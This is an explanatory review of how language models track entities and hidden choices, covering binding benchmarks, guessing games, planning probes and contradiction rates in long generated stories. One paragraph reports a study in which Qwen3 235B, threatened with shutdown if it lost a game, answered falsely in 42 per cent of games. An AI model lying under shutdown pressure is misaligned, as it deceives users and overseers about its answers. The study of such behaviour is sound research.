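The frontier models in the 2026 benchmark with four levels of change also score close to the maximum on tests in which each sentence simply gives something a new value. They still fail at the two harder levels when the texts are very long. In one version of the hardest level, Taylor moves to wherever Bob is at that moment, and then Alice moves to wherever Carol is, so the model has to determine where Bob and Carol are before it can place Taylor and Alice.

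Smaller models still have trouble with the easier levels. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, two Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters were right about 90 per cent of the time when new values replaced old ones, but performed at chance on trades of any length. Models also did much better when the values were "magic numbers" scattered through an essay than when the same sequence appeared as instructions for filling in a spreadsheet, so a score from a single format can give a false impression of a model's ability.

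The best score on the box task above, 64.9 per cent, comes from a 2024 study, so it doesn't show what current models can do. Even a model with a perfect score on the standard version might not track entities reliably, because that version never includes the situations in which a removal tag causes mistakes.

Longer tests can reveal differences between models that all pass short ones. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lengthens a series of swaps among four locations and estimates how many swaps it takes for a model's accuracy to drop to chance, one in four. Around that length, it also asks which two locations were swapped last, and tests whether the model can answer when the text states the final arrangement outright. These checks help distinguish a failure of tracking from a failure to read the last instruction or understand the question.

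### Learning to track

Even a small model can learn the box task. Kim and Schuster trained T5-base on it, and the model became nearly perfect on new texts of the same kind. When they trained it only on texts with one or two operations, it still got more than 45 per cent right on longer ones. It did much worse when the wording changed, and when the test texts were both longer and worded differently, it no longer beat the guessing program. A T5 trained on the task from random weights almost always answered that the box was empty, so the original training on ordinary text must have helped.

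Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, watched the ability develop from nothing. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 38 million parameters on 450,000 short programs. Each had 16 lines that gave a letter either a digit or the value of another letter, followed by a question about one letter. A shortened program could look like this:

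```
k = 4
d = 7
p = k
m = p
#m:
```

The answer is 4, because m leads to p, p leads to k, and k is 4. In a story, the same chain might be that Mirel's lantern matches Tovan's, Tovan's matches Oska's, and Oska's is green. The programs had chains of one to four steps, along with other chains irrelevant to the question.

Accuracy rose in two sudden jumps, with a long plateau between them:

| Training steps | Accuracy (%) | What the model had learned |
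|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12 | to answer with a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | up to 56 | to give the digit on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99 | to follow the chain |

The model's errors in the middle phase revealed the shortcut. The model was right more than 90 per cent of the time when the answer was on the first line, and about 65 per cent when it was on the second. It also did better on long chains than on short ones, which would be unlikely if it were following the chains. Long chains tended to start near the top of a program, so the first digit was often the right answer.

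Wu and colleagues found evidence for the general method using interchange interventions. They changed the digit at the start of a chain and copied vectors from the altered run into the original, at different layers and tokens. In the fully trained model, when the answer was not near the top, several attention heads in layers 6 to 9 moved the digit from one line of the chain to the next. One of these heads handled both the second and the third step, which suggests that the model uses a similar representation for each.

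The model never lost its first shortcut. Even late in training, when the answer was on the first line, copying the vector at the final colon in the network's early layers changed the answer more than 80 per cent of the time. This was because the digit had gone directly to the end of the program without passing along the chain. The general method evidently developed on top of this shortcut and overrides it when the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

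Keeping the shortcut limited the finished model. It handled programs of 2 to 25 lines well if the answer was on the second line or later. But if the answer was on the first line, which looks like the easiest case, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The shortcut depended on programs being about as long as those in training.

The general method extended further. Although the model had trained on chains of no more than four steps, it accurately followed chains of up to 13 when the answer was not near the top of the program. This may be less impressive than it sounds because, if these programs also had 16 assignments, a chain of 13 would leave only three other lines, and so few wrong digits to choose from.

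Memorisation can't explain the results, because withholding a tenth of the letter-digit combinations from training hardly affected accuracy on them. Six training runs from different random starting points went through the same three phases. But the network was tiny and was not trained on language, and it is unknown whether large language models learn to track entities in similar stages.

The trained network also did not appear to keep a record of every variable. Wu and colleagues used linear probes to look for each variable's current value after every line. The best probe identified 31 per cent of the assigned values, and it identified the complete set only 9 per cent of the time. The result matches what Tang and colleagues found with the boxes, although both studies relied on linear probes.

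## Does a model settle a property before it writes it down?

In the box task, the text determines what each box contains, so every question has a right answer even if the model hasn't worked it out. In other cases, the text hasn't yet determined the property. Suppose a model is writing a mystery in which someone steals Mirel's lantern, and so far either Tovan or Oska could have done it. Or suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of a number and keep it secret. In both cases, the model may not have settled on an answer before it writes one down.

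A model can't make a random choice and store it without writing it, as Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*. The program that runs the model usually draws each token at random, according to the probabilities the model has computed. This draw is the only random step, and its result goes into the text. The text and weights fully determine the model's vectors, so the vectors can hold a choice only if it also follows from the text and weights, as it would if the model always chose the number seven.

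If the text so far makes it 60 per cent likely that Tovan is the thief and 40 per cent likely that Oska is, the model has not settled on either until it writes something that rules one of them out. Generating the ending again could produce a different thief, and both endings could fit the clues.

### The twenty-questions argument

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds made this argument in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) using the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object at the start and keep to it, whereas a chatbot produces each answer to fit the ones before. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which would not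 happen if it had chosen one at the start.

Shanahan and colleagues describe the objects that still fit as being in "superposition", a range that narrows with each answer. They describe a chatbot's character in the same way, as a range of characters compatible with the conversation so far. They are describing behaviour and take no position on whether the model represents these possibilities internally.

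Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, built a classroom version of the game and gave an example with Gemini 2.5 Flash. After the model had said that its object was man-made, the user asked 16 times, each time from the same point in the conversation, whether the object was relatively small. The model said "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. Continuing the game from one "yes" led to a lamp, and continuing from one "no" led to a car. "Relatively small" is vague, so a player thinking of a lamp might also answer either way, but would not go on to say that the object has four wheels and transports people.

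Regenerating a reply can't prove that a model selected an object in advance. If the program always takes the most probable token, the model will output the same object every time, even if it computes the object only at the end.

### Staying consistent without a secret

A player with no secret can still answer without contradicting itself. If the secret is a number from 1 to 4, a player who chooses at random at the start will have a number above 1 with probability 3/4. A player who hasn't chosen can say "above 1" with the same probability, then "above 2" with probability 2/3, and finally name 3 or 4 with equal probability. The chance of ending on 4 is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4, the same as if the player had chosen at the start.

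Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated this in Bulls and Cows. The host has a secret five-digit number with no repeated digits, and tells the guesser how many digits of each guess are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. Guessers needed 5.92 guesses on average, whether or not the host had a number. A host without one answered each guess as if the secret were a number chosen at random from those that fit the earlier answers. A guesser therefore can't tell from the length of a game whether there was a secret.

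A host that has not chosen a number has to check each answer against all the earlier ones. In the simulation, a host that ignored the earlier answers contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79 per cent of games. A host that respected them on 95 per cent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 per cent of games.

Kocakir and Ugurdag also played five games with ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. Each time, it replied that it had a number, and in every game it contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game its answers had ruled out every number except 73685, but it rejected that guess. When asked for its number at the end, it gave one that contradicted most of its earlier answers in four of the games, and in the other it replied that it had forgotten. This is a small sample from one account, and it doesn't show how the strongest text models would do.

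### Secret numbers and imagined objects

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, tested 17 models with a simpler game. The prompt asked the model to think of a number from 1 to 10, and included a reply saying that it had done so. For each number, the experimenters asked 200 times, always starting from the same prompt, whether that was the one. If pᵢ is the share of "yes" answers for the number i, an honest player with a number should give

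p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ ≈ 1

Seven of the models never output "yes" for any number, so their total was 0. This is probably because "no" is the right answer to nine out of ten such guesses.

Three models had totals between 0.98 and 1.2, but that doesn't show that they had chosen a number. A model that said "yes" to each of the ten numbers a tenth of the time would also total 1. One version of GPT-4o totalled 1.09 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty, so its good result with ten looks like luck. The experimenters also wrote the reply in which the model claimed to have a number, so even the models that reason before answering had no earlier turn in which to choose one.

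In another test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions per trial comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, and GPT-4o in 173. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models check their earlier answers because they have no object in mind. But when every question named the object, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 trials, so the lack of an object explains only a small part of its failures.

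A third task shows how much written reasoning helps. The models had to think of four numbers, then copy, move and discard them following instructions that always leave two equal numbers. Without written reasoning, the best model gave two equal numbers in 26 per cent of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, did so in all 150 trials.

### Hangman with and without private notes

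In Hangman, the host chooses a secret word and the other player guesses its letters. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four open models play as host. After four turns, they copied the conversation into six branches. In the first, they asked for the word. In each of the other five, they asked whether it was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the letters guessed so far, and one was the word the model had revealed in the first branch. The model passed if it confirmed that word, rejected the other four and had not given the word away earlier.

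The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed:

| What the model could see from earlier turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Conversation and a retrieval memory (best of four systems) | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Conversation and all its private reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Conversation and short private notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

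The retrieval memories didn't help because they store what the conversation contains, and the secret word was never in it. The private notes, which the model rewrote on every turn, usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the space the full reasoning needed.

Notes helped less reliably when the models played a patient with a secret illness. The notes raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26 to 96 per cent, but Qwen3 32B's only from 12 to 18. Qwen3 32B often named the illness during the conversation, which counted as a failure.

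Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model whose only input is the conversation can't both leave more than one word possible and guarantee answers that match a fixed word. Suppose the letters so far fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The right answer is yes for "jazz" and no for "fuzz", but the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's probability of answering yes is the same too.

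The argument assumes that either word could be the secret after the same conversation. It would not apply to a model that always chose "jazz" after a particular opening, because that model could work out the same word again on every turn. This is possible in principle, but the low scores show that these models rarely did it.

### What models prepare in advance

Models prepare some words before writing them. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing these features and strengthening one for "green" changed the last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. In a sample of 25 other poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70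 per cent of the time.

The planned word also shaped the words before it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the phrase leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". But they found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Having two candidates ready also fits the superposition view, because the model had narrowed the possibilities without settling on one.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if the model's representation of a future word both causes that word and shapes the text leading up to it. One test used the opening "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". Qwen3 14B chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the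 planned word made "an" less likely. In rhyming couplets, the Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

Probes can make planning look more common than it is. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui's probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in models from three families, but interchange interventions showed that only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information there. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters, so researchers don't agree on how widespread planning is.

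Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, asked models to continue a story with one sentence that introduces an animal. Before a model wrote anything, a probe could predict better than chance which of four animals it would choose. The probe's accuracy fell in the middle of the sentence and rose again near the animal's name. Dong and colleagues did not test whether the information the probe detected affected the choice. A story's opening can also make one animal more likely, and a probe could detect this even if the model had planned nothing.

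The strongest evidence therefore shows planning only about one line of verse ahead. None of these experiments tests whether a model settles on a thief several chapters before revealing one. A method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) could help test this. It samples alternative continuations from each token of a finished response and measures the distribution of final answers, which can change abruptly at a single token. In a mystery, the thief would be settled at the point after which nearly every continuation names the same person.

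### When earlier reasoning disappears

A choice can be in three places, which differ in what happens to it on the next turn:

| Where the choice is | What can be there | On the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Internal vectors | only what follows from the text so far | the model can compute it again from the same text |
| Private scratchpad | any choice the model has written there | it survives only if the system keeps the scratchpad |
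| Visible text | any choice the model has written there | it remains in the context, but the user can read it |

Suppose a model writes in its scratchpad that Oska stole the lantern, and then writes a first chapter with clues that point to her. If the system deletes the scratchpad before the next turn, only the clues remain. If they also fit Tovan, the model may make him the thief in the second chapter.

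The vectors for the first chapter can't preserve the choice either. They might have contained traces of Oska's guilt, because the model first computed them with the scratchpad in its context. But the system can reuse stored vectors only if all the text before them is unchanged, so it has to recompute these once the scratchpad is gone.

Companies differ in whether they keep a model's reasoning from earlier turns. Kocakir and Ugurdag cite OpenAI guidance that describes discarding reasoning after each turn, although developers can now choose to keep it. Anthropic's system removed earlier reasoning for older Claude models but keeps it by default for newer ones. Keeping the reasoning preserves a choice only if the model wrote the choice down.

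In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models play twenty questions and write their chosen object in a labelled field in every reply. In ordinary games, no model denied every remaining object, a common failure in games without private notes. But when the researchers threatened in the prompt to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen3 235B denied every remaining object in 42 per cent of games. Writing a choice down gives a model something to stay consistent with, but the model may still answer falsely.

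For number games, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that ordinary software, instead of the model, draw the secret number, store it and score the guesses. Before the first guess, the software would show the user a code computed from the number and some random data. The code doesn't reveal the number, but at the end the user can check that it matches the number, which shows that the number never changed.

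## How often do models contradict their own long stories, and what reduces it?

A long story may involve hundreds of facts, and every new sentence has to agree with them all. Unlike the single secret in a guessing game, which never appears in the conversation, most of these facts are in the text. To measure consistency, researchers usually have a second model read each finished story and list the contradictions.

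### Contradictions per 10,000 words

Several research groups use the same test, ConStory-Bench. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built it from 2,000 prompts that each ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a plot idea, while others supply an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an ending. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, collects passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs and quotes both sides of each contradiction. It looks for 19 kinds of error:

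| Category | Kinds of error |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, faulty causes, abandoned plot threads |
| Characters | memory, knowledge, changing skills, forgotten abilities |
| World | broken world rules, ignored social norms, changing geography |
| Facts and details | appearance, names, quantities |
| Narration and style | point of view, tone, style |

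A story's *consistency error density* is its number of errors per 10,000 words, so two errors in 8,000 words give 2.5. A model's score is the average over its stories. According to *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), the official measure counts each kind of error at most once per story. If two characters' eyes change colour, the story still gets only one appearance error.

Scores ranged from 0.113 to 3.664. The table shows some of them:

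| Model | Density | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

The judge detected about one error for every eleven stories by GPT-5. It detected equally few per story for GPT-4o, but those stories fell far short of the requested length and were only about a seventh as long. Most models had the highest error density when the prompt gave only a plot idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.67 on those prompts and between 0.39 and 0.50 on the others.

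The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length, even though doubling the length quadruples the number of sentence pairs that could conflict. This slower growth may mean that models cope well with the extra facts, or that the judge misses more contradictions in longer texts.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier. *MUSE* (2026) tests newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but it uses only 38 of the prompts and a different judge, so its results can't be added to this table.

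### Which of these errors concern entities?

The errors most relevant to entity tracking are those about appearance, names, and what a character remembers, knows or can do. Shifts in tone and abandoned plot threads have little to do with it. In one published example, a character called Dorian has blue eyes, but eleven paragraphs later he and his twin Kael have matching emerald eyes.

Li and colleagues publish densities for the five categories but not for each of the 19 kinds. Facts and details was the largest category for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed by timeline and plot. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, give figures for all 19 kinds, using their own judge. In 10,000-word stories written in one go, the entity errors made up 27 per cent of the contradictions reported for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.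 Quantities are a borderline case, because they include characters' ages but also prices and the sizes of armies. Adding them raises the shares to 44 and 43 per cent. A model's overall density of contradictions is therefore only a rough guide to how well it tracks entities.

### Position and uncertainty

Li and colleagues also recorded where in a story each fact appeared and where the judge found the conflicting passage. The table gives the averages for several kinds of error, as percentages of the story's length:

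| Kind of error | Fact | Contradiction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 23 | 49 | 30 |
| Quantities | 23 | 41 | 24 |
| Geography | 20 | 39 | 31 |
| Memory | 22 | 38 | 25 |
| Names | 22 | 34 | 23 |
| Point of view | 14 | 12 | 5 |

They conclude that contradictions cluster between 40 and 60 per cent of the way through, although most of the averages are below that range. The labels also seem unreliable. The average gap for geography is 31 points, but the average positions of the fact and the contradiction are only 19 points apart. That can happen only if the passage labelled as the contradiction sometimes comes before the fact.

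Two sentences picked at random from a story would fall, on average, a third and two thirds of the way through. The reported contradictions come well before the two-thirds point, so they don't show that models do especially badly in the middle. The judge may simply detect more contradictions in the first half.

Another finding concerns how certain a model was when it wrote the erroneous passages. Li and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

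H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. In passages with errors, entropy was 12 per cent higher than in the whole text for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and 19 per cent higher for one with 4 billion. The smaller model's increase is like choosing evenly among 2.4 tokens instead of 2.1.

Li and colleagues suggest that a writing program could check the story whenever entropy rises. But they compared the erroneous passages with the whole text, which includes many easily predicted words. Names, dates and numbers are probably harder to predict even when the model gets them right. Comparing the errors with correct statements of the same kind would show whether high entropy predicts errors.

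### Can the judge be trusted?

To test the judge, o4-mini, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors. The judge found 55 per cent of them. Two professional web novelists found 17 per cent according to the study's text, or 14 per cent according to its results table. They earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, so their score is weak evidence of what a careful reader would find.

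Of the errors the judge reported, 88 per cent were planted. The rest count as false alarms, although some could be real mistakes that the writing model made by accident. Some of the published examples also look doubtful. In one, a narrator says they have been hitchhiking since a decade before the millennium, and later says it has been about six years. The judge took the first statement to mean ten years of hitchhiking, but both statements could be true if the story takes place around 1996. The judge also can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate contradiction, such as one that sets up a surprise ending.

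Judges may also miss more contradictions in longer stories. In a trial with an early version of their writing system, Wan and Chen had a judge read whole stories of 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words. It reported 3.7, 6.8 and 9.3 contradictions per story, so the number per word fell by about half from the shortest stories to the longest. Wan and Chen attribute this drop to the judge, which can't list every contradiction in such a long text.

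To solve this, they insert a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words. The judge reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. It therefore has about the same amount of text to check whatever the story's length, and can still use the whole story as evidence. The one exception is abandoned plot threads, which it looks for throughout the story.

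This works only if the judge can find a fact from tens of thousands of words earlier. Wan and Chen planted 120 explicit contradictions, with the two conflicting statements up to 101,000 words apart, and their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported every one. A weaker judge had found 93 per cent in the shorter stories but 53 per cent in the longer ones. The planted statements were conspicuous, however, so the test doesn't show how many subtle contradictions the judge misses.

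When Wan and Chen inserted pairs of statements that agreed with each other, the stronger judge wrongly reported a quarter of them as contradictions of the type under test. It also tended to report a single planted contradiction under about four different types, so counting its reports overstates the number of contradictions.

Wan and Chen's densities are many times higher than those of ConStory-Bench. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 10,000-word stories in one go, the density was 5.4 even with each kind of error counted once, compared with 0.113 for the older GPT-5 in the original test. This doesn't show that newer models are worse, because densities for the same model also differ widely between studies. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 12,000 words with o4-mini as the judge, while Wan and Chen measured 6.2 at 10,000 words. Wan and Chen's prompts all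 came from the task that gives only a plot idea, but on five such prompts *ConWriter* still measured only 1.3. The judge and its instructions probably explain most of the difference. Densities are therefore useful for comparing systems within one study, but not for estimating how many mistakes a typical story contains.

### Finding planted plot holes

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) also tests models as readers, using fairy tales, myths and other short stories that people wrote, with contradictions planted in some of them. A program chose a fact from a story's first act, had a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false, and then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. If the first act gave Mirel a blue lantern, for example, the later acts might treat the lantern as having always been red. At least three people checked each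 result, and the final set contains 207 altered stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words.

The model has to decide whether a story contains a contradiction, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A longer set has 200 fairy tales that average 2,703 words. These are some of the scores:

| Reader | Short stories (%) | Longer stories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 56 |
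| o1, medium effort | 70 | 61 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning in writing | 64 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 53 |

The human readers were nine undergraduates studying English, who read a sample of 50 stories. Their mistakes were mostly missed details, whereas models often flagged things that were not contradictions, such as a character bluffing. Models also made tracking mistakes, such as miscounting the surviving characters. More reasoning seldom helped. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini wrote about five times as much reasoning as at its lowest, but was worse at pointing out the conflicting sentences.

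All these models are old, and no scores for the leading models of 2026 seem to have been published. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) uses the stories to train models, but it repeats the original figures for the strongest models. The poor results on longer stories therefore do not show a limit on current models.

Ahuja and colleagues then ran their best detector on stories that models had rewritten or summarised. The detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second model call to check its findings. It found contradictions in 14 per cent of the short originals and in 27 to 53 per cent of the versions that models had moved to a modern setting. It also found them in 31 per cent of the longer tales and in at least 45 per cent of the summaries. The comparison with summaries is less certain, because they were shorter than the originals and the detector's accuracy depends on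 length.

A model can contradict a story without confusing one entity's properties with another's. Sometimes it omits a change, as in a tale where a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. The model's summary left out the waking, so the dragon seemed to chase the prince in his sleep. A model can also keep a detail that no longer suits the world of the story. In some modern versions, a horse talked to its owner and nobody was surprised.

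### A written record of the story

A transformer can't revise the vectors at earlier positions, but a program around it can keep notes that the model rewrites as the story changes. Wan and Chen built such a system, which needs no additional training. It works as follows:

1. The model plans the story as a list of chapters, with a description and target length for each. The plan then stays fixed.
2. Before each chapter, the model receives the original request, the plan and the current record, but none of the earlier chapters.
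3. It can use re-reading tools, which return either a whole earlier chapter or the eight passages that best match a search.
4. It writes the chapter. The program rejects any draft that misses the target length by more than 20 per cent.
5. If it notices a contradiction, it can replace the faulty passage in this chapter or an earlier one.
6. It updates the record, which the program passes on to the next chapter.

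The record has three parts: characters, past events, and promises that the story has not yet kept, such as an unexplained clue. In a novel about Mirel, the chapter with the trade might change it like this:

| Part | Before the chapter | After the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Mirel is at home and has the blue lantern. | Mirel is at the ferry and has the red lantern. |
| Past events | Tovan found a map in the mill. | Tovan found a map in the mill. Mirel and Tovan traded lanterns. |
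| Unkept promises | Mirel must learn who made the blue lantern. | Mirel must learn who made the blue lantern. |

A character's new entry replaces the old one, so the blue lantern disappears from Mirel's description. Events accumulate, and a promise stays in the record until the model marks it as kept. At the end of one 110,700-word story, the record had entries for 17 characters, 153 events and 6 promises. It was about 18,500 words long, a sixth of the story's length.

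#### Results from 10,000 to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen compared this with a *rolling summary*, a free-form account of the story that the model rewrites after every chapter. Both methods used the same plans. The comparison covered 100 prompts, or 50 at the greatest length, and the table shows the reported contradictions per 10,000 words, counting every report:

| Target length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
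|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The record helped DeepSeek at every length. It helped Luna in longer stories but made no difference at 10,000 words, perhaps because a strong model can fit most of what matters in so short a story into a summary. At 100,000 words, it reduced the density by 39 per cent for DeepSeek and 23 per cent for Luna. When each kind of error is counted only once, Luna's improvement at that length is no longer statistically significant.

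The effect on entity errors also differed between the models. At 100,000 words, the record halved DeepSeek's errors about characters' memories and about appearance, and cut its errors about names by three quarters. Luna made fewer memory errors, but its rates for appearance and names hardly changed. Wan and Chen attribute DeepSeek's gains to the record storing such details word for word, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Luna had the same kind of record.

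Despite the extra structure, a story of 100,000 words cost $1.32 with the record and $1.39 with the summary, because the provider charges much less for text that the model has recently processed. The judge rated the writing slightly higher with the record, but no human readers rated it.

#### Record or re-reading?

The system combines two sources of information about earlier chapters, so Wan and Chen removed each in turn. They did this with DeepSeek at 20,000 words:

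| Version | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Errors about names |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.4 | 0.22 |
| No record | 9.4 | 0.43 |
| No re-reading or correction | 9.8 | 0.48 |
| Rolling summary | 10.9 | 0.48 |

Both the record and the re-reading tools helped. Without the record, the model reread earlier chapters 53 times per story instead of 31, but still made more errors. The largest increase was in errors about timeline and plot, including abandoned plot threads. Without the re-reading tools, the model made more errors about factual details, for which the exact wording matters. That version also couldn't correct earlier passages, but this probably made little difference, since the full system corrected fewer than one passage per story at this length.

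#### How facts drift and how errors stick

Wan and Chen traced some contradictions through the stories and summaries. In one novel, anyone born after 1990 is vulnerable to a dangerous videotape, so birth dates are essential to the plot. In an early chapter, Dr Vale says she was born in 1961. A later summary changes this to approximately 1963, and a chapter near the end gives the date as 6 February 1963. The summary was over 4,000 words long, so lack of space doesn't explain the change. Each rewrite could change a detail. In the version with the record, once a chapter had given Vale's year of birth, the later entries about her repeated it.

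The record can also preserve a mistake. In a horror story by Luna, Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the first chapter, but a later chapter calls him Bishop Haldane. Luna stored the new name, and every later chapter that mentioned the bishop used it. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story, compared with 6 in the version with a summary. The program doesn't check new entries against earlier chapters, and Luna almost never searched for them. Wan and Chen suggest adding such a check.

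Training can also improve the process. Wan and Chen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and rewarded it for consistent chapters, good writing and accurate updates to the record. After 48 steps, its density had fallen from 15.6 to 12.1. They ran the training once and tested the model on only 20 prompts.

### Knowledge graphs and checks on each scene

Another way to store facts is a *knowledge graph*, a collection of short statements that each link two things, such as "Mirel – carries – red lantern". A system called DOME builds one as it writes and retrieves the statements that seem relevant to the next part. In Wan and Chen's tests with DeepSeek, DOME's 10,000-word stories had 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 9.3 when the model wrote the story in one go. DOME also made about 3,500 calls to the model per story.

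Li, Yang and colleagues also tested DOME and counted only about 32 calls per story with the same model. The two groups evidently ran different versions of DOME, so neither result settles whether knowledge graphs are useful. In the second study, DOME reduced DeepSeek's density at 3,000 and 6,000 words and raised it slightly at 12,000.

Their own system, ConWriter, checks each scene before adding it to the story. It records permanent facts, such as the rules of the world, separately from facts that change. For every scene, it works out what must be true beforehand, what must be true afterwards, and what must not happen. For example, before Mirel and Tovan trade lanterns, Mirel must have the blue one and Tovan the red one. Afterwards, Mirel must have the red one and Tovan the blue one, and neither may have both. The model writes the scene, the system checks it against these conditions, and the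 model rewrites only the sentences that break them. A scene that still fails after several attempts can't change the recorded facts.

ConWriter also uses the model's uncertainty, much as Li, Guo and colleagues proposed. It checks scenes more thoroughly when they contain sentences the model was uncertain about. It measures this uncertainty from token probabilities where they are available, and otherwise estimates it more crudely from the vocabulary and punctuation.

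The table gives the average density for three models, with o4-mini as the judge:

| Minimum length in words | Model alone | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 12,000 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

These figures come from only 20 stories per model and length. With DeepSeek at 3,000 words, ConWriter's density of 0.13 comes from a single reported error in all 20 stories. Removing the record of changing facts raised the density to 0.75, removing the checks raised it to 0.68, and removing the uncertainty signal raised it to 0.55. But the stories written without one of these parts were about twice as long as the full system's, so the missing part was not the only difference.

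With its checks, ConWriter used about eight times as many tokens as DeepSeek writing alone on a sample of stories. It also worked poorly with GPT-5 on longer stories. When the checks reported many errors, the model sometimes failed to fix them, or fixed them but left the story shorter than required.

No one has compared the two systems with the same judge and prompts, so it is unclear which works better. Ablations of both systems show that keeping a record of changing facts helps. ConWriter checks a scene against its record before accepting it, which might have caught the renamed bishop. Wan and Chen's system lets the model consult the original text, which helps when the record leaves something out.

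### Are these contradictions binding failures?

No published study seems to have traced a contradiction in a long story, such as Dorian's blue eyes turning emerald, to a model losing its internal link between the character and the property. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) comes closest, but it traces conflicts through a system of several cooperating agents. It found a likely source in the agents that play the characters in 89 inconsistent stories, and only in the component that decides what happens in the world in another 27. This identifies the part of the system where a conflict began, but not the mechanism in the model that produced it.

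Many contradictions have causes that don't involve binding:

- **The fact was missing.** Dr Vale's original year of birth was no longer in the summary, so even perfect binding could not have recovered it.
- **The story had not settled it.** A model may write clues that fit one thief and later choose another, because it had never fixed on either.
- **The program drew an unlikely word.** Li, Guo and colleagues' entropy measurements used random sampling. If a model gives "blue" a probability of 95 per cent and "emerald" the rest, it has retrieved the right colour but will still write the wrong one in about one story in twenty.
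- **The model left out an explanation.** In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a list of established facts places a character called Dallas on the bridge of a spaceship. The model wrote that he was standing in a doorway and added that he was not on the bridge. It had apparently retrieved his location, but it moved him without describing how he got there.

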